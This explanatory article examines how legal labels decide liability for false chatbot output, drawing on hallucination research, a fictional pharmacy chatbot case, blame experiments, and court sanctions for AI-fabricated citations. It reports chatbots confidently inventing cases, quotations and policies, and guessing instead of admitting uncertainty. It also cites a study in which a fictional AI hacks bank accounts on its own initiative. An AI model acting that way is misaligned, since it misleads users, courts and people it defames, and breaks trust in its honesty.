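# How the labels used for false chatbot output shape legal liability and regulation

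## What a legal label decides about a false chatbot answer

Courts and regulators decide who, if anyone, is legally responsible when a chatbot tells someone something untrue. They mostly use rules older than chatbots, drawn from contract, negligence, defamation, consumer protection, product liability and data protection law. "False output" is a neutral term for any untrue statement by a chatbot, whatever its cause. Engineers and journalists mostly say "hallucination", a word that some researchers dispute and that is not a legal category. A lawyer has to use a legal label instead, such as misrepresentation, defamation or defect. Each label has its own test, which can determine who pays and whether carelessness matters. Two labels can also lead to the same defendant paying the same sum, and the choice between them then affects only how the case is described.

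### Why language models produce fluent falsehoods

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text which words tend to follow which. When a user types a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It adds one of the likelier tokens to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This basic procedure has no separate step that checks whether the finished sentences are true. Some chatbots first search the web or a company's documents, but the text they retrieve becomes more input to the same procedure.

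Models rarely make grammar or spelling mistakes because grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, but a stranger's birthday follows no such pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates in the requested format, all wrong.

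Errors in the training text explain some false output, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a model would produce falsehoods even if every text it learned from were true. Their proof compares writing with an easier task, which is sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can double as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and as invalid otherwise. Now let the sorter loose on a mixture, half of it valid statements and half random errors. The two tasks are linked by an inequality:

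rate of false output ≥ 2 × (rate of sorting mistakes) − V/E − δ

V/E is the number of valid answers divided by the number of erroneous ones. δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the training text. Both corrections are small for birthdays. V/E is small because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities. So wherever the training text gives no basis for telling true statements from false ones, the model will produce falsehoods at a substantial rate.

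The result is simpler for isolated facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear only once can be used to estimate how many never appear, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

The proof covers only base models, which have completed only this first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a developer could build a system that never hallucinates by combining a database of answers with a calculator and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. Cossio (2025), however, in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, cites an earlier theorem to argue that hallucination is inevitable in any computable model. That theorem assumes that every possible input has a single correct output and counts any other output as a hallucination,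 which can include an honest "I don't know". It therefore shows that no model can be right about everything, but not that every model must assert falsehoods. The difference matters in law because a company accused of carelessness has a stronger defense if nobody could have prevented the error.

After the first stage, developers train the model further, partly to make it more accurate, and compare the results on standard tests. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. Under right-or-wrong marking, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than a blank, so developers who tune a model for high scores tend to produce one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the instructions. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns one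 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points. At 90%, the penalty is nine points, so a guess raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above 90%. Web search reduces errors but leaves the incentive in place, because guessing still improves the expected score on these tests whenever the search finds nothing useful.

This second half of the argument is about incentives, and it does not measure how much of any model's error rate comes from the tests. Still, three of the four authors work at OpenAI, a leading developer, and they trace part of the problem to choices the industry makes.

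### How often it happens

Some tests penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, covers factual questions in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. The rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, declines 30 and gets 10 wrong therefore has a hallucination rate of 25%, although only 10% of its responses are false.

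A model with broad knowledge does not necessarily refrain from guessing when it doesn't know an answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model on the test, with 68% of the questions right, but it is not among the three with the lowest hallucination rates.

The trend is harder to judge. When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) appeared in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the old and new scores are not comparable. For legal questions, *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which hallucination rates on US federal court cases ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, but both models are long out of date. The paper also suggests, without measuring it, that people who represent themselves in court may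 get more false answers than lawyers, because they describe their problem in lay terms and the model may build on their mistaken premises.

None of these figures gives the error rate of a chatbot on a shop's website. That rate depends on which model the shop pays for, which documents the shop supplies and what its customers ask.

### An invented case

Ana is not a real person. She uses the chatbot on her pharmacy's website, which runs on a developer's model and carries the notice "AI can make mistakes". Four things go wrong:

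- (a) The chatbot tells her that her 400-euro medicine is refundable.
- (b) It tells her that the medicine is safe with her other tablets. She takes them together and ends up in hospital.
- (c) It tells her that the medical regulator struck off Dr Berg, who had advised against the medicine, for fraud.
- (d) Her lawyer then files a brief that a chatbot wrote, and the brief cites a case that does not exist.

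The three statements to Ana are all false. An engineer might well classify all four incidents as likely-sounding text with no sound basis, but the harm differs in each. Ana could lose money in (a) and her health in (b). In (c) the injured person is a doctor who never used the chatbot, and in (d) a judge and an opposing party waste time looking for a case.

### Who may have to answer

HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* explains that AI has no legal personality in English law, so a chatbot cannot be a defendant there. Only a person or a company can be held responsible for its false answer, and it is possible that nobody will be.

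English law is a convenient place to look for candidates, because a group of lawyers has recently gone through it label by label. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement of about 130 pages from July 2026, deals with harm that nobody caused deliberately. The taskforce, an industry-led body, concludes that existing law can largely cope without a special AI regime. Its statement binds no court, but English judges have adopted its earlier ones on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*

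The developer is the company that builds or trains the model. The deployer, here the pharmacy, is the business that offers a chatbot to its own customers. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it offers ChatGPT to the public. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* also lists application developers, who may turn a developer's general-purpose model into a finished product for the deployer.

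The user is the person who puts questions to the chatbot. Ana is a user and also the injured party in (a) and (b). Users can also cause harm by passing on a false answer, as Ana's lawyer does. A lawyer who uses a chatbot owes professional duties to a client and to the court. The judge who reads the brief sees a lawyer's signature and may not know that a chatbot was involved.

Contracts between these parties often fix in advance who bears a loss. Without a contract, this is harder to decide, as Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* observes, and the law of tort (civil wrongs outside contract) has to fill the gap. Dr Berg has no contract with either the pharmacy or the developer.

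### Five questions behind every label

Whichever label a claimant chooses, a court has to decide whose act or statement the output is, whether liability requires fault, what the claimant must prove, what excuses the defendant, and what remedy or safeguard follows.

Attribution is the legal step that treats a chatbot's output as the act or statement of a person or company. It is usually easy for a letter or a newspaper article because somebody wrote it. But no human composed the sentence about Dr Berg, and quite possibly nobody at the pharmacy or the developer ever read it. Young (2026), in *When chatbots mislead*, argues that the traditional rules on misrepresentation depend on human intention and agency, and that autonomous systems strain both. Attribution could instead depend on what the company did with the output. On A&O Shearman's reading of the taskforce's statement, liability for a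 misstatement may arise where a legal person made the statement, had it made on its behalf, or adopted it. Lawyers could still dispute what counts as adopting a sentence that nobody at the company has seen. Some labels avoid the problem by treating the chatbot as a thing the company supplied, so nobody needs to have made a statement.

Labels also differ in whether the claimant must prove fault. Under fault-based liability, the claimant must show that the defendant was careless or reckless, or acted on purpose. A program has no intentions, so the court looks instead at the people who built or deployed it. It might ask what the developer knew about the model's error rate, or whether the pharmacy tested the chatbot on questions about drug combinations before putting it online. Under strict liability, the defendant is liable for a certain kind of event, such as an injury from a defective product,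 however careful the defendant was. The claimant still has to show that the event was of that kind and that it caused the harm.

A false statement alone is rarely enough to win a claim. Negligence usually requires a duty of care, a breach of it and resulting harm. CMS's *UKJT consultation*, which discusses the taskforce's January 2026 draft statement, predicts that negligent misrepresentation cases will depend on whether someone assumed responsibility for the information and whether it was reasonable to rely on it. An English defamation claimant must instead show serious harm. Ana and Dr Berg could therefore bring the same chat transcript to court but need quite different supporting evidence.

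They would first need the transcript. A model can answer the same question differently each time, as the three birthdays show, so a claimant who kept no copy may be unable to reproduce the answer. The company's logs may then be the only record of what the chatbot told her.

The available defences depend on the test for liability. Proof of reasonable care defeats a claim based on fault, but generally not a claim under strict liability. The claimant's own carelessness often reduces the award without defeating the claim. A defendant may also rely on a disclaimer, which is either a notice that output may be wrong or a contract term that limits liability for it. A notice such as "AI can make mistakes" might affect whether it was reasonable for Ana to trust the answer about refunds. It is harder to see how a notice addressed to Ana could bind Dr Berg, who was never in the conversation.

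If the claim succeeds, the usual remedy is damages, money that compensates for a loss. A court can also grant an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, with a penalty for disobedience. Ana's hospital stay is over, so only money can help her. Dr Berg may care more that the chatbot never repeats the fraud story, and in many European legal systems a claimant can obtain an injunction for this without proving fault. Complying is harder for a developer than for a newspaper, which can take an article down, because the sentence about Dr Berg may not be stored in any file. The model generated it from probabilities and could generate a variant tomorrow, so the developer has to filter the output or change the model, and neither is certain to prevent every rewording.

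Besides private claims, regulators can fine a company or order it to change a product, and a judge can sanction (penalize) a lawyer for misconduct in the case. The prospect of any of these also affects what companies do beforehand. A&O Shearman names record-keeping, due diligence, disclaimers, transparency and human oversight as practical safeguards. The safeguards a company will pay for depend a good deal on the label it expects to face. A warning under the chat window costs almost nothing and may be worth having where a claim depends on whether the claimant reasonably relied on the answer, but it helps much less where the claimant never saw it.

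## Hallucination, confabulation, fabrication: the everyday words

Most people would say that the pharmacy's chatbot "hallucinated" Ana's refund. Critics of the word say that it misdescribes the technology and makes a company's faulty product sound like an accident that nobody could have prevented. If they are right, the word might affect who pays for Ana's loss.

### What each word implies

The competing words are all at home in descriptions of people. Used of a person, they carry different implications:

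| Word | What the person does | Intent to deceive | Control | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Perceives something that is not there | No | None | Low |
| Confabulation | Fills a gap in memory with a false account and believes it | No | Little | Likely wherever memory fails |
| Fabrication | Makes something up | Usually | Full | Depends on the motive |
| Bullshit | Talks without caring whether it is true | Not about the facts, but perhaps about the speaker's purpose | Full | High, since truth was never the aim |
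| Error | Gets something wrong | No | Left open | Left open |

Of the three words, only "hallucination" involves perception. Researchers who apply these words to chatbots often mean much less by them and disagree about their definitions. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) collects definitions from the research literature. One robotics paper equates hallucination with unpredictable outputs, while a paper on law describes a "tendency for generating false information". A company can plan for a tendency, so the second definition would help someone suing the company, while the first would help the company defend itself.

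Sources also define these words differently. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), an article in the payments trade press, uses "confabulation" only for a system that fills a gap in its knowledge with something plausible, such as an invented company policy, and calls made-up citations "hallucinations". *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a medical review, uses "fabrication" for any source or document that does not exist, without implying that the model meant to deceive anyone. PYMNTS would therefore call the non-existent case in Ana's lawyer's brief a hallucination and the refund a confabulation. In the medical review's terms, the case would be a fabrication and the refund a hallucination.

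### The case against "hallucination", and for it

In *ChatGPT*, an editorial for the journal *Schizophrenia*, Emsley (2023) describes asking the chatbot for studies on antipsychotic treatment and the thalamus, a region deep in the brain. It supplied five references. The first was a real study that did not focus on the thalamus, and Emsley could not trace three of the other four. When Emsley told ChatGPT to check one of the false references, it apologized and gave a replacement. That replacement was also wrong, and so was the next one.

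In an editorial, Emsley objects to the word "hallucination" because a hallucination is a false perception, which false chatbot output is not. Emsley prefers "fabrications and falsifications", terms from the US Office of Research Integrity's definition of scientific misconduct. But misconduct requires someone to commit it, and Emsley concedes that "confabulation" would be the better word if we assume no malicious intent.

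In 2024, the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater proposed the term "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk produced without concern for whether it is true. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only this indifference, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They argue that a language model produces at least soft bullshit, because its function is to produce text that resembles human writing. Its true and false answers come from the same process, so calling only the false ones hallucinations wrongly suggests that the process failed in those cases.

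Chatbots are now trained for accuracy, which weakens this argument's claim that they are built to sound convincing rather than to be accurate. Web search has also weakened its doubt that connecting a model to a database or search engine would help much. Still, a model that guesses because tests reward guessing, as Kalai and colleagues describe, is close to what Frankfurt had in mind.

*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, published on Springer Nature Communities, argues that Frankfurt's concept does not fit a system that is not an agent. This objection seems weaker against soft bullshit, which requires no intention, but it has some force in law. Although many legal rules treat recklessness about the truth as a serious fault, anyone who uses "bullshit" as an accusation in court has to show that people at the company didn't care whether the answers were true.

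"Hallucination" also has defenders. Osler's *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) summarizes a 2025 argument by Gunkel and Coghlan, who point out that "bullshit" is itself a human metaphor, although many who favor the term reject human-like language for machines. Gunkel and Coghlan do not object to metaphors, and they think "hallucinate" and "confabulate" are more apt. Osler is inclined to use several metaphors and to judge each by how well it helps us understand the threats a system poses.

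A simpler defence of "hallucination" is that technical terms outgrow their origins, as "computer virus" did: people use the term without thinking the program is alive. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* defines a hallucination as well-formed text that is factually incorrect, a definition that doesn't involve perception. This is a good answer to the complaint that the word is inaccurate, at least among specialists, but a juror who knows the word mainly from medicine may still think of the older meaning.

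### What official bodies and courts call it

The best-known official text to avoid "hallucination" as its main term is a 2024 profile on generative AI from NIST, the US government's standards institute. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, also known as AI 600-1, lists "confabulation" among twelve risks and defines it as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. Besides false output, the definition covers output that departs from the user's prompt or contradicts something the system generated earlier in the same conversation.

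One reason for the choice, given in a footnote, is that some people who commented on the draft said "hallucination" and "fabrication" anthropomorphize the technology, or attribute human characteristics to it. The footnote does not explain why "confabulation" is any better, and the term, which comes from the psychology of memory, seems open to the same objection. HITRUST, which certifies companies' information security, also prefers "confabulation", but mainly because it regards hallucination as often a useful feature of systems that involve chance, whereas people almost never want confabulation.

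For liability, NIST's explanation of what causes false output may matter more than the word it chose. The profile calls confabulations "a natural result of the way generative models are designed", and a claimant could quote this against a company that called a false answer a freak event. Because the profile is voluntary, the quotation would be evidence of what the industry knew but wouldn't show that the company broke a rule. The profile's parent document, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), is under revision, but as of mid-2026 NIST listed no newer version of the generative AI profile.

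Judges mostly encounter the problem as invented citations, and they often use blunter words than "hallucination". According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), there is no settled taxonomy of hallucinations, but courts tend to recognize the "fake case" and the "fake quote from a real case". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Concludes Filings (from >250-Lawyer Firm) Contained AI Hallucinations* (2025) uses "hallucinations" in its headline, but the judge in the California case it reports, *Tovar v. American Automatic Fire Suppression*, wrote "fabricated legal authorities". The ruling also quotes a rule that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation, "whether provided by generative AI or any other source".

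"Fabricated" need not mean that anyone lied. In a ruling quoted in Spill's *Court finds AI hallucinations in filing by former state senate candidate*, a court saw only two plausible explanations for some "fabricated citations", that a person had knowingly invented them or that an AI system had produced them. A federal judge in Texas, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, used the milder phrase "erroneous AI citations" while complaining about the time it takes to find them.

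Some courts use "hallucination" without meaning to soften the error. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, quoted in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, warned lawyers against "passing off an AI hallucination as an innocent typographical error". The warning treats "typographical error" as a euphemism for the more embarrassing "hallucination". No judge appears to have objected in a published opinion that "hallucination" is itself a euphemism.

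### Does the word protect companies?

The word "hallucination" may lead judges and regulators to blame companies less for false chatbot output. This argument assumes that the word suggests an involuntary and unpredictable event, that people blame a company less when they think it had less control over what happened, and that judges and regulators react much as other people do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more general version of the worry, in which companies evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent".

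In its medical sense, "hallucination" suggests something involuntary. So does "confabulation", so NIST's term would not remove the problem. The impression that false answers are unpredictable is largely mistaken, although it can still influence a jury. Nobody can say in advance which of the pharmacy chatbot's answers will be false, but the pharmacy can test a sample and estimate how many will be. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) goes further and treats confabulations as systematic, a product of an architecture that favors statistically likely text over truth.

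There is better evidence about control. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave about 160 people in Britain and the United States one of three short stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. The stories differed in who chose the goal (making money) and who chose the method. Participants then rated the blame of the user and of the AI separately, from 0 to 100:

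| Who decided | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and method | 86.7 | 47.4 | 0.96 |
| User chose the goal, AI the method | 49.7 | 73.7 | 0.48 |
| AI chose goal and method | 49.4 | 73.2 | 0.44 |

The effect size is the average gap between the two ratings, divided by how much that gap varied from person to person. By the usual convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The blame assigned to the user fell by 37 points when the AI chose the method. Letting it choose the goal as well made almost no further difference.

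This supports the premise for users. But when Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story, participants judged it highly causal despite its distance from the harm. Adding the developer also reduced how much causality they attributed to the user, but not to the AI. People also seem to hold humans to a stricter standard than AI. When the roles were reversed, with the AI giving the instructions and a human doing the hacking, participants consistently saw the human as the greater cause.

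These stories varied what the AI did, whereas an earlier line of research on art looked at how the AI was described. That research started from a portrait made with AI and auctioned at Christie's. *Understanding and Creating Art with AI* (2021) reports that Epstein and colleagues noted that human-like language about the system had greatly increased public interest in the work. *Co-creation and ownership for AI radio* (2022) reports that they also found that some people think of AI as a tool and others as an agent, and that which view people hold is associated with how they allocate credit and responsibility among the humans involved.

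The 2020 result fits poorly with the argument that human-like words protect companies. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) reports that when a description presented the AI as an agent, people moved some credit and responsibility from the artist to the developer of the technology, even if the artist had made the final selection. If the same holds for false answers, human-like language might help a deployer such as the pharmacy, which uses someone else's model, and hurt the developer. That is a large assumption, because credit for a portrait is very different from blame for a hospital stay. The same review cites a 2025 study by Formosa and colleagues in which people held a creator less responsible the more help the creator had received. This did not depend entirely on whether the helper was a human or an AI, so human-like language can't fully explain the shift in responsibility.

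*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a courtroom, with 199 Americans recruited online as mock jurors. Each read two of four stories about accidental harm involving generative AI, such as a system that deleted a business's data, and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Of the 190 participants in the main analysis, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story. Participants blamed the AI more often in the two stories in which the deployer had contributed to the harm (about 40% and 37% of responses) than in the two in which it had not (16% and 10%).

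The researchers then told the participants that the AI could not legally bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants had first divided the fault identically in a story about a leaked manuscript: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One of them moved the AI's 15% to the deployer. Another divided it among the other three in proportion to their existing shares. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the deployer's to 30%. Under a rule that reduces compensation by the victim's share of fault, a victim who had lost $100,000 would recover $90,000 on the first participant's figures and $75,000 on the third's.

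Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". At least part of the AI's share went to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 responses (73%). Much of that is rescaling, which many American courts and statutes also use when one wrongdoer cannot pay, but 26 of 95 responses (27%) shifted more than rescaling would. Blaming the machine can therefore save a company money at the victim's expense.

It is unclear whether the word "hallucination" causes this. If human-like language were the main cause, we might expect people who see AI as human-like to blame it more. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants to what extent the AI systems they use every day can plan and control themselves, and to what extent those systems can feel pleasure and pain. The correlations with blame were 0.12 and 0.11, and neither was clearly different from zero. Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot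 apologies, distinguished between the responsibility of the code, the programmer and the company.

None of these experiments varied the word "hallucination", and none tested judges or regulators. No study appears to have compared jurors who read that a chatbot "hallucinated" with jurors who read that it "gave a false answer", with everything else the same. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* likewise concludes that we still need controlled research on the effects of human-like framing. A version of Nguyen and colleagues' design with two wordings would probably be enough to compare the two phrases, and it would be cheap to run.

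For judges and regulators, the only evidence is their decisions. The rulings on invented citations show no sign that the word "hallucination" makes judges more lenient, but they are a weak test, because a lawyer has a duty to check citations whatever caused the mistake. A Canadian tribunal's 2024 decision against Air Canada is more relevant. The airline had in effect suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal member, whom PYMNTS quotes, called this "a remarkable submission". Regulators have even used psychiatric language against companies. US state attorneys general have complained of "delusional outputs", and Italian consumer cases have dealt with whether chatbot companies warned users about hallucinations.

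The third premise therefore looks doubtful for professionals. That doubt matters less in the United States, where lay jurors decide many injury claims, so the experiments on ordinary people are directly relevant. The argument is much weaker in England and most of continental Europe, where judges decide nearly all such cases.

### How a familiar name can count against the company

A company that calls a false answer a hallucination also admits that the problem is familiar enough to have a name. Cambridge Dictionary even made "hallucinate" a word of the year. This admission could hurt the company in a negligence case, where a claimant usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable. A pharmacy whose chatbot invented a refund policy, for example, would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the error. A less familiar term, or a vague phrase such as "unexpected output", might serve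 a defendant better.

A developer might accept that false answers are foreseeable but argue that some are unavoidable and that it did everything reasonable to reduce them. The dispute would then move from whether the developer could have known about the risk to how it responded, for example whether it stopped the chatbot from answering medical questions at all.

The same reasoning applies to users. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* tells lawyers that the many cases of invented citations have made the risks of unverified AI use "well known". Ana's lawyer would therefore struggle to plead ignorance. A company could make the same argument against Ana, saying that anyone who has heard of hallucinations should have checked with a pharmacist before taking the tablets. But she may know the word and still be unable to tell which of the chatbot's answers is false, while the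 pharmacy has the staff and records to check.

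## Misconduct: fabricated citations in court

Courts treat an invented citation as misconduct by whoever filed it. A lawyer who signs a brief adopts every sentence in it, so it matters much less where the sentences came from, and courts rarely face the attribution problem raised by a chatbot on a pharmacy's website. In March 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit penalized two Tennessee lawyers for more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements, without expressly finding that they had used AI (LawNext, *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations*, 2026). In *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026), a federal trial court likewise took the view that a lawyer's duty and the standards for sanctioning a breach are the same with or without AI.

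The lawyer is at fault for citing a case without reading it. The same would be true if the citation had come from a careless trainee, so "the chatbot hallucinated" explains the error but doesn't excuse it.

### Mata v. Avianca

In the first well-known case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in February 2022 over an injury on a flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. The treaty that governs such claims sets a two-year limit, so his lawyers needed legal authority for their argument that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that limit. Their research subscription gave them poor access to federal cases, so one of them turned to ChatGPT.

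Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. One, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, listed a real judge, Patrick Higginbotham, as a panel member. His colleague Elrod (2026) recounts this in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a later ruling on fabricated citations.

Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases, and the judge, Kevin Castel, asked for copies. Mata's lawyers then filed supposed extracts from the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. One of them asked for more time, falsely claiming to be on vacation. In June 2023, Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them and to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. According to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of such decisions, Castel based the finding of bad faith on "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading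 statements to the Court". Had the lawyers admitted the mistake when Avianca first raised it, he might not have been able to sanction them at all under the rule he applied.

### The duties that a filer breaches

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign every paper filed in a federal trial court. By signing, they certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe their legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. An invented case is not existing law, and someone who never looked it up has not made a reasonable inquiry, even if they sincerely trusted the chatbot.

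Carelessness is therefore usually enough to breach Rule 11, but not always enough for a penalty. When an opponent asks for sanctions, the filer can avoid them by withdrawing the paper within 21 days. The filer has no such chance if the judge raises the matter, so federal courts in New York have required bad faith before imposing sanctions on their own initiative. Castel was acting on his own initiative, so the later untrue statements mattered a great deal.

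In a 2024 case, however, a judge in the same court imposed no sanction. Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's lawyer, had found three cases with Google's chatbot Bard and passed them to his own lawyer, who cited them without checking. None of the cases existed, but the judge found carelessness rather than bad faith.

Rule 11 does not apply to appeals, but federal appeals courts can sanction lawyers for frivolous appeals under Rule 38 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. Intent is irrelevant under Rule 38 because the test judges conduct objectively, as Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* explains. In February 2026 the Tenth Circuit sanctioned a lawyer under this rule for seven invented citations, although she said she had not meant to misrepresent anything.

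The Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026), the Tennessee case, distinguishes two kinds of frivolous appeal. An appeal is frivolous as filed if no argument could have won it, and frivolous as argued if the arguments made were worthless. Whiting's appeal was frivolous as argued because his lawyers relied on fake cases, though some real ones might have supported it. Genuine citations elsewhere in the brief did not help the lawyers.

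Rule 38 covers only costs and attorneys' fees. To fine the lawyers as well, the court had to use the inherent power that any court has to protect its own proceedings, which in the Sixth Circuit requires bad faith. Bush applies a three-part test: the case lacked merit, the lawyers knew or should have known it, and they had an improper purpose. He finds the improper purpose partly in their attempt to force a result that the law did not allow. Almost any brief built on invented cases would fit that description, and "should have known" covers carelessness, so this test may not be very demanding. However, these two lawyers had also refused to tell the court whether they used AI or how they checked their citations, and had called its order void, so the ruling does not settle what would happen to a careless lawyer who admitted the mistake.

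The duty of candor in the American Bar Association's model rules forbids lawyers from *knowingly* making a false statement of law or fact to a court. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies the first, unwitting filing of a fake case as a failure of competence and diligence. The lawyer breaches the duty of candor by still relying on the case after learning that it is fake or having strong reason to suspect it. English barristers face a stricter rule, which also forbids recklessly misleading the court.

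### How the state of mind affects the penalty

The main rulings make it possible to compare what courts found with what they did about it:

| Case | False material | State of mind found | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Cohen* (New York, 2024) | 3 invented cases | Careless, no bad faith | None |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free* (California, 2025) | 21 of 23 quotations in the opening brief | Had not read the cases; no intent needed | $10,000 |
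| *Fletcher v. Experian* (Fifth Circuit, 2026) | 16 invented quotations, 5 other misstatements | Had not checked, then evaded questions | $2,500 |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* (Alabama, 2025) | Invented citations in two motions | Tantamount to bad faith | Removal from the case, public reprimand, referral to the bar |
| *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023) | At least 6 invented cases | Bad faith | $5,000 shared, letters to client and judges |
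| *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Sixth Circuit, 2026) | More than two dozen fake citations and misstatements | Bad faith | $15,000 each, opponents' fees, double costs |

More serious findings don't always bring larger fines. The lawyer in *Noland*, whom nobody accused of lying, paid more than the lawyers in *Mata*. A lawyer's state of mind mainly determines which powers a court can use. Under some rules, carelessness is enough for an award of costs or a fine, but bad faith gives a judge much more discretion.

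The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* used that freedom because she thought the number of similar cases showed that fines and public embarrassment were not deterring lawyers. Three lawyers from a large firm were defending Alabama's former prisons chief against a claim by an inmate. One had added citations from ChatGPT without checking them, and the other two had let the motions go out under their names. The judge removed all three from the case and ordered them to show her ruling to their other clients and to the judges in their other cases.

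The lawyer in *Noland* had written his own drafts and used ChatGPT to improve the prose, apparently unaware that it might add false quotations. The court published its opinion as a warning, and other courts now quote its "read and verified" rule. But it refused to award fees to the other side, whose lawyers had not noticed the fakes either. According to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Attorney Sanctioned Over AI-Generated Citations in Filing*, a Texas lawyer named Chang first blamed a Westlaw research tool for errors in his citations, then realized that ChatGPT had altered them while polishing his draft. The court struck his motion.

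In the Fifth Circuit case, the lawyer, Heather Hersh, first told the court that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges searched the free databases she named and found none of the false quotations. She admitted using AI only when they asked her directly, and they did not believe her claim that she had used it only to organize her arguments and shorten paragraphs. Elrod writes that the court would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if Hersh had been more forthcoming.

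Other courts have reduced or increased penalties according to what the lawyer did after the error came to light. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data and has read many of the orders, quotes a similar remark from the Ninth Circuit in *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), where the court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before it for six months. A Colorado lawyer discovered the fake cases before a hearing, kept quiet and then blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had breached their duties but fined only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

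The main English ruling, *Ayinde v. Haringey* (June 2025), distinguishes more sharply between states of mind. A barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a homeless man's claim against a London council. An earlier judge had ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each in wasted costs. Carelessness was enough for that order, which covers conduct that is "improper, unreasonable or negligent". Contempt of court, which can lead to prison, requires more than carelessness. The barrister denied having used AI. The judges reasoned that she had either cited fake cases deliberately or lied about using AI, and that either would justify contempt proceedings. They decided not to bring them, partly because she was so junior, and referred her to her regulator.

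The judges heard a second case at the same time, in which a solicitor had filed legal research done by his own client with the help of AI. Of the 45 authorities cited, 18 did not exist. The solicitor had not known this and apologized, so he was not in contempt. The judges referred him to his regulator as well, even though his client had supplied the fake citations.

### How many cases there are

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, includes a decision in his database if it discusses the use of AI more than in passing and the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is not enough, although he makes an exception for some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. Most entries concern fake citations. He does not try to track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court.

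The database held 206 cases in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American. Vaquill downloaded the data and counted 885 American entries (about 59%) for people representing themselves and 587 (about 39%) involving lawyers. Entries involving American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

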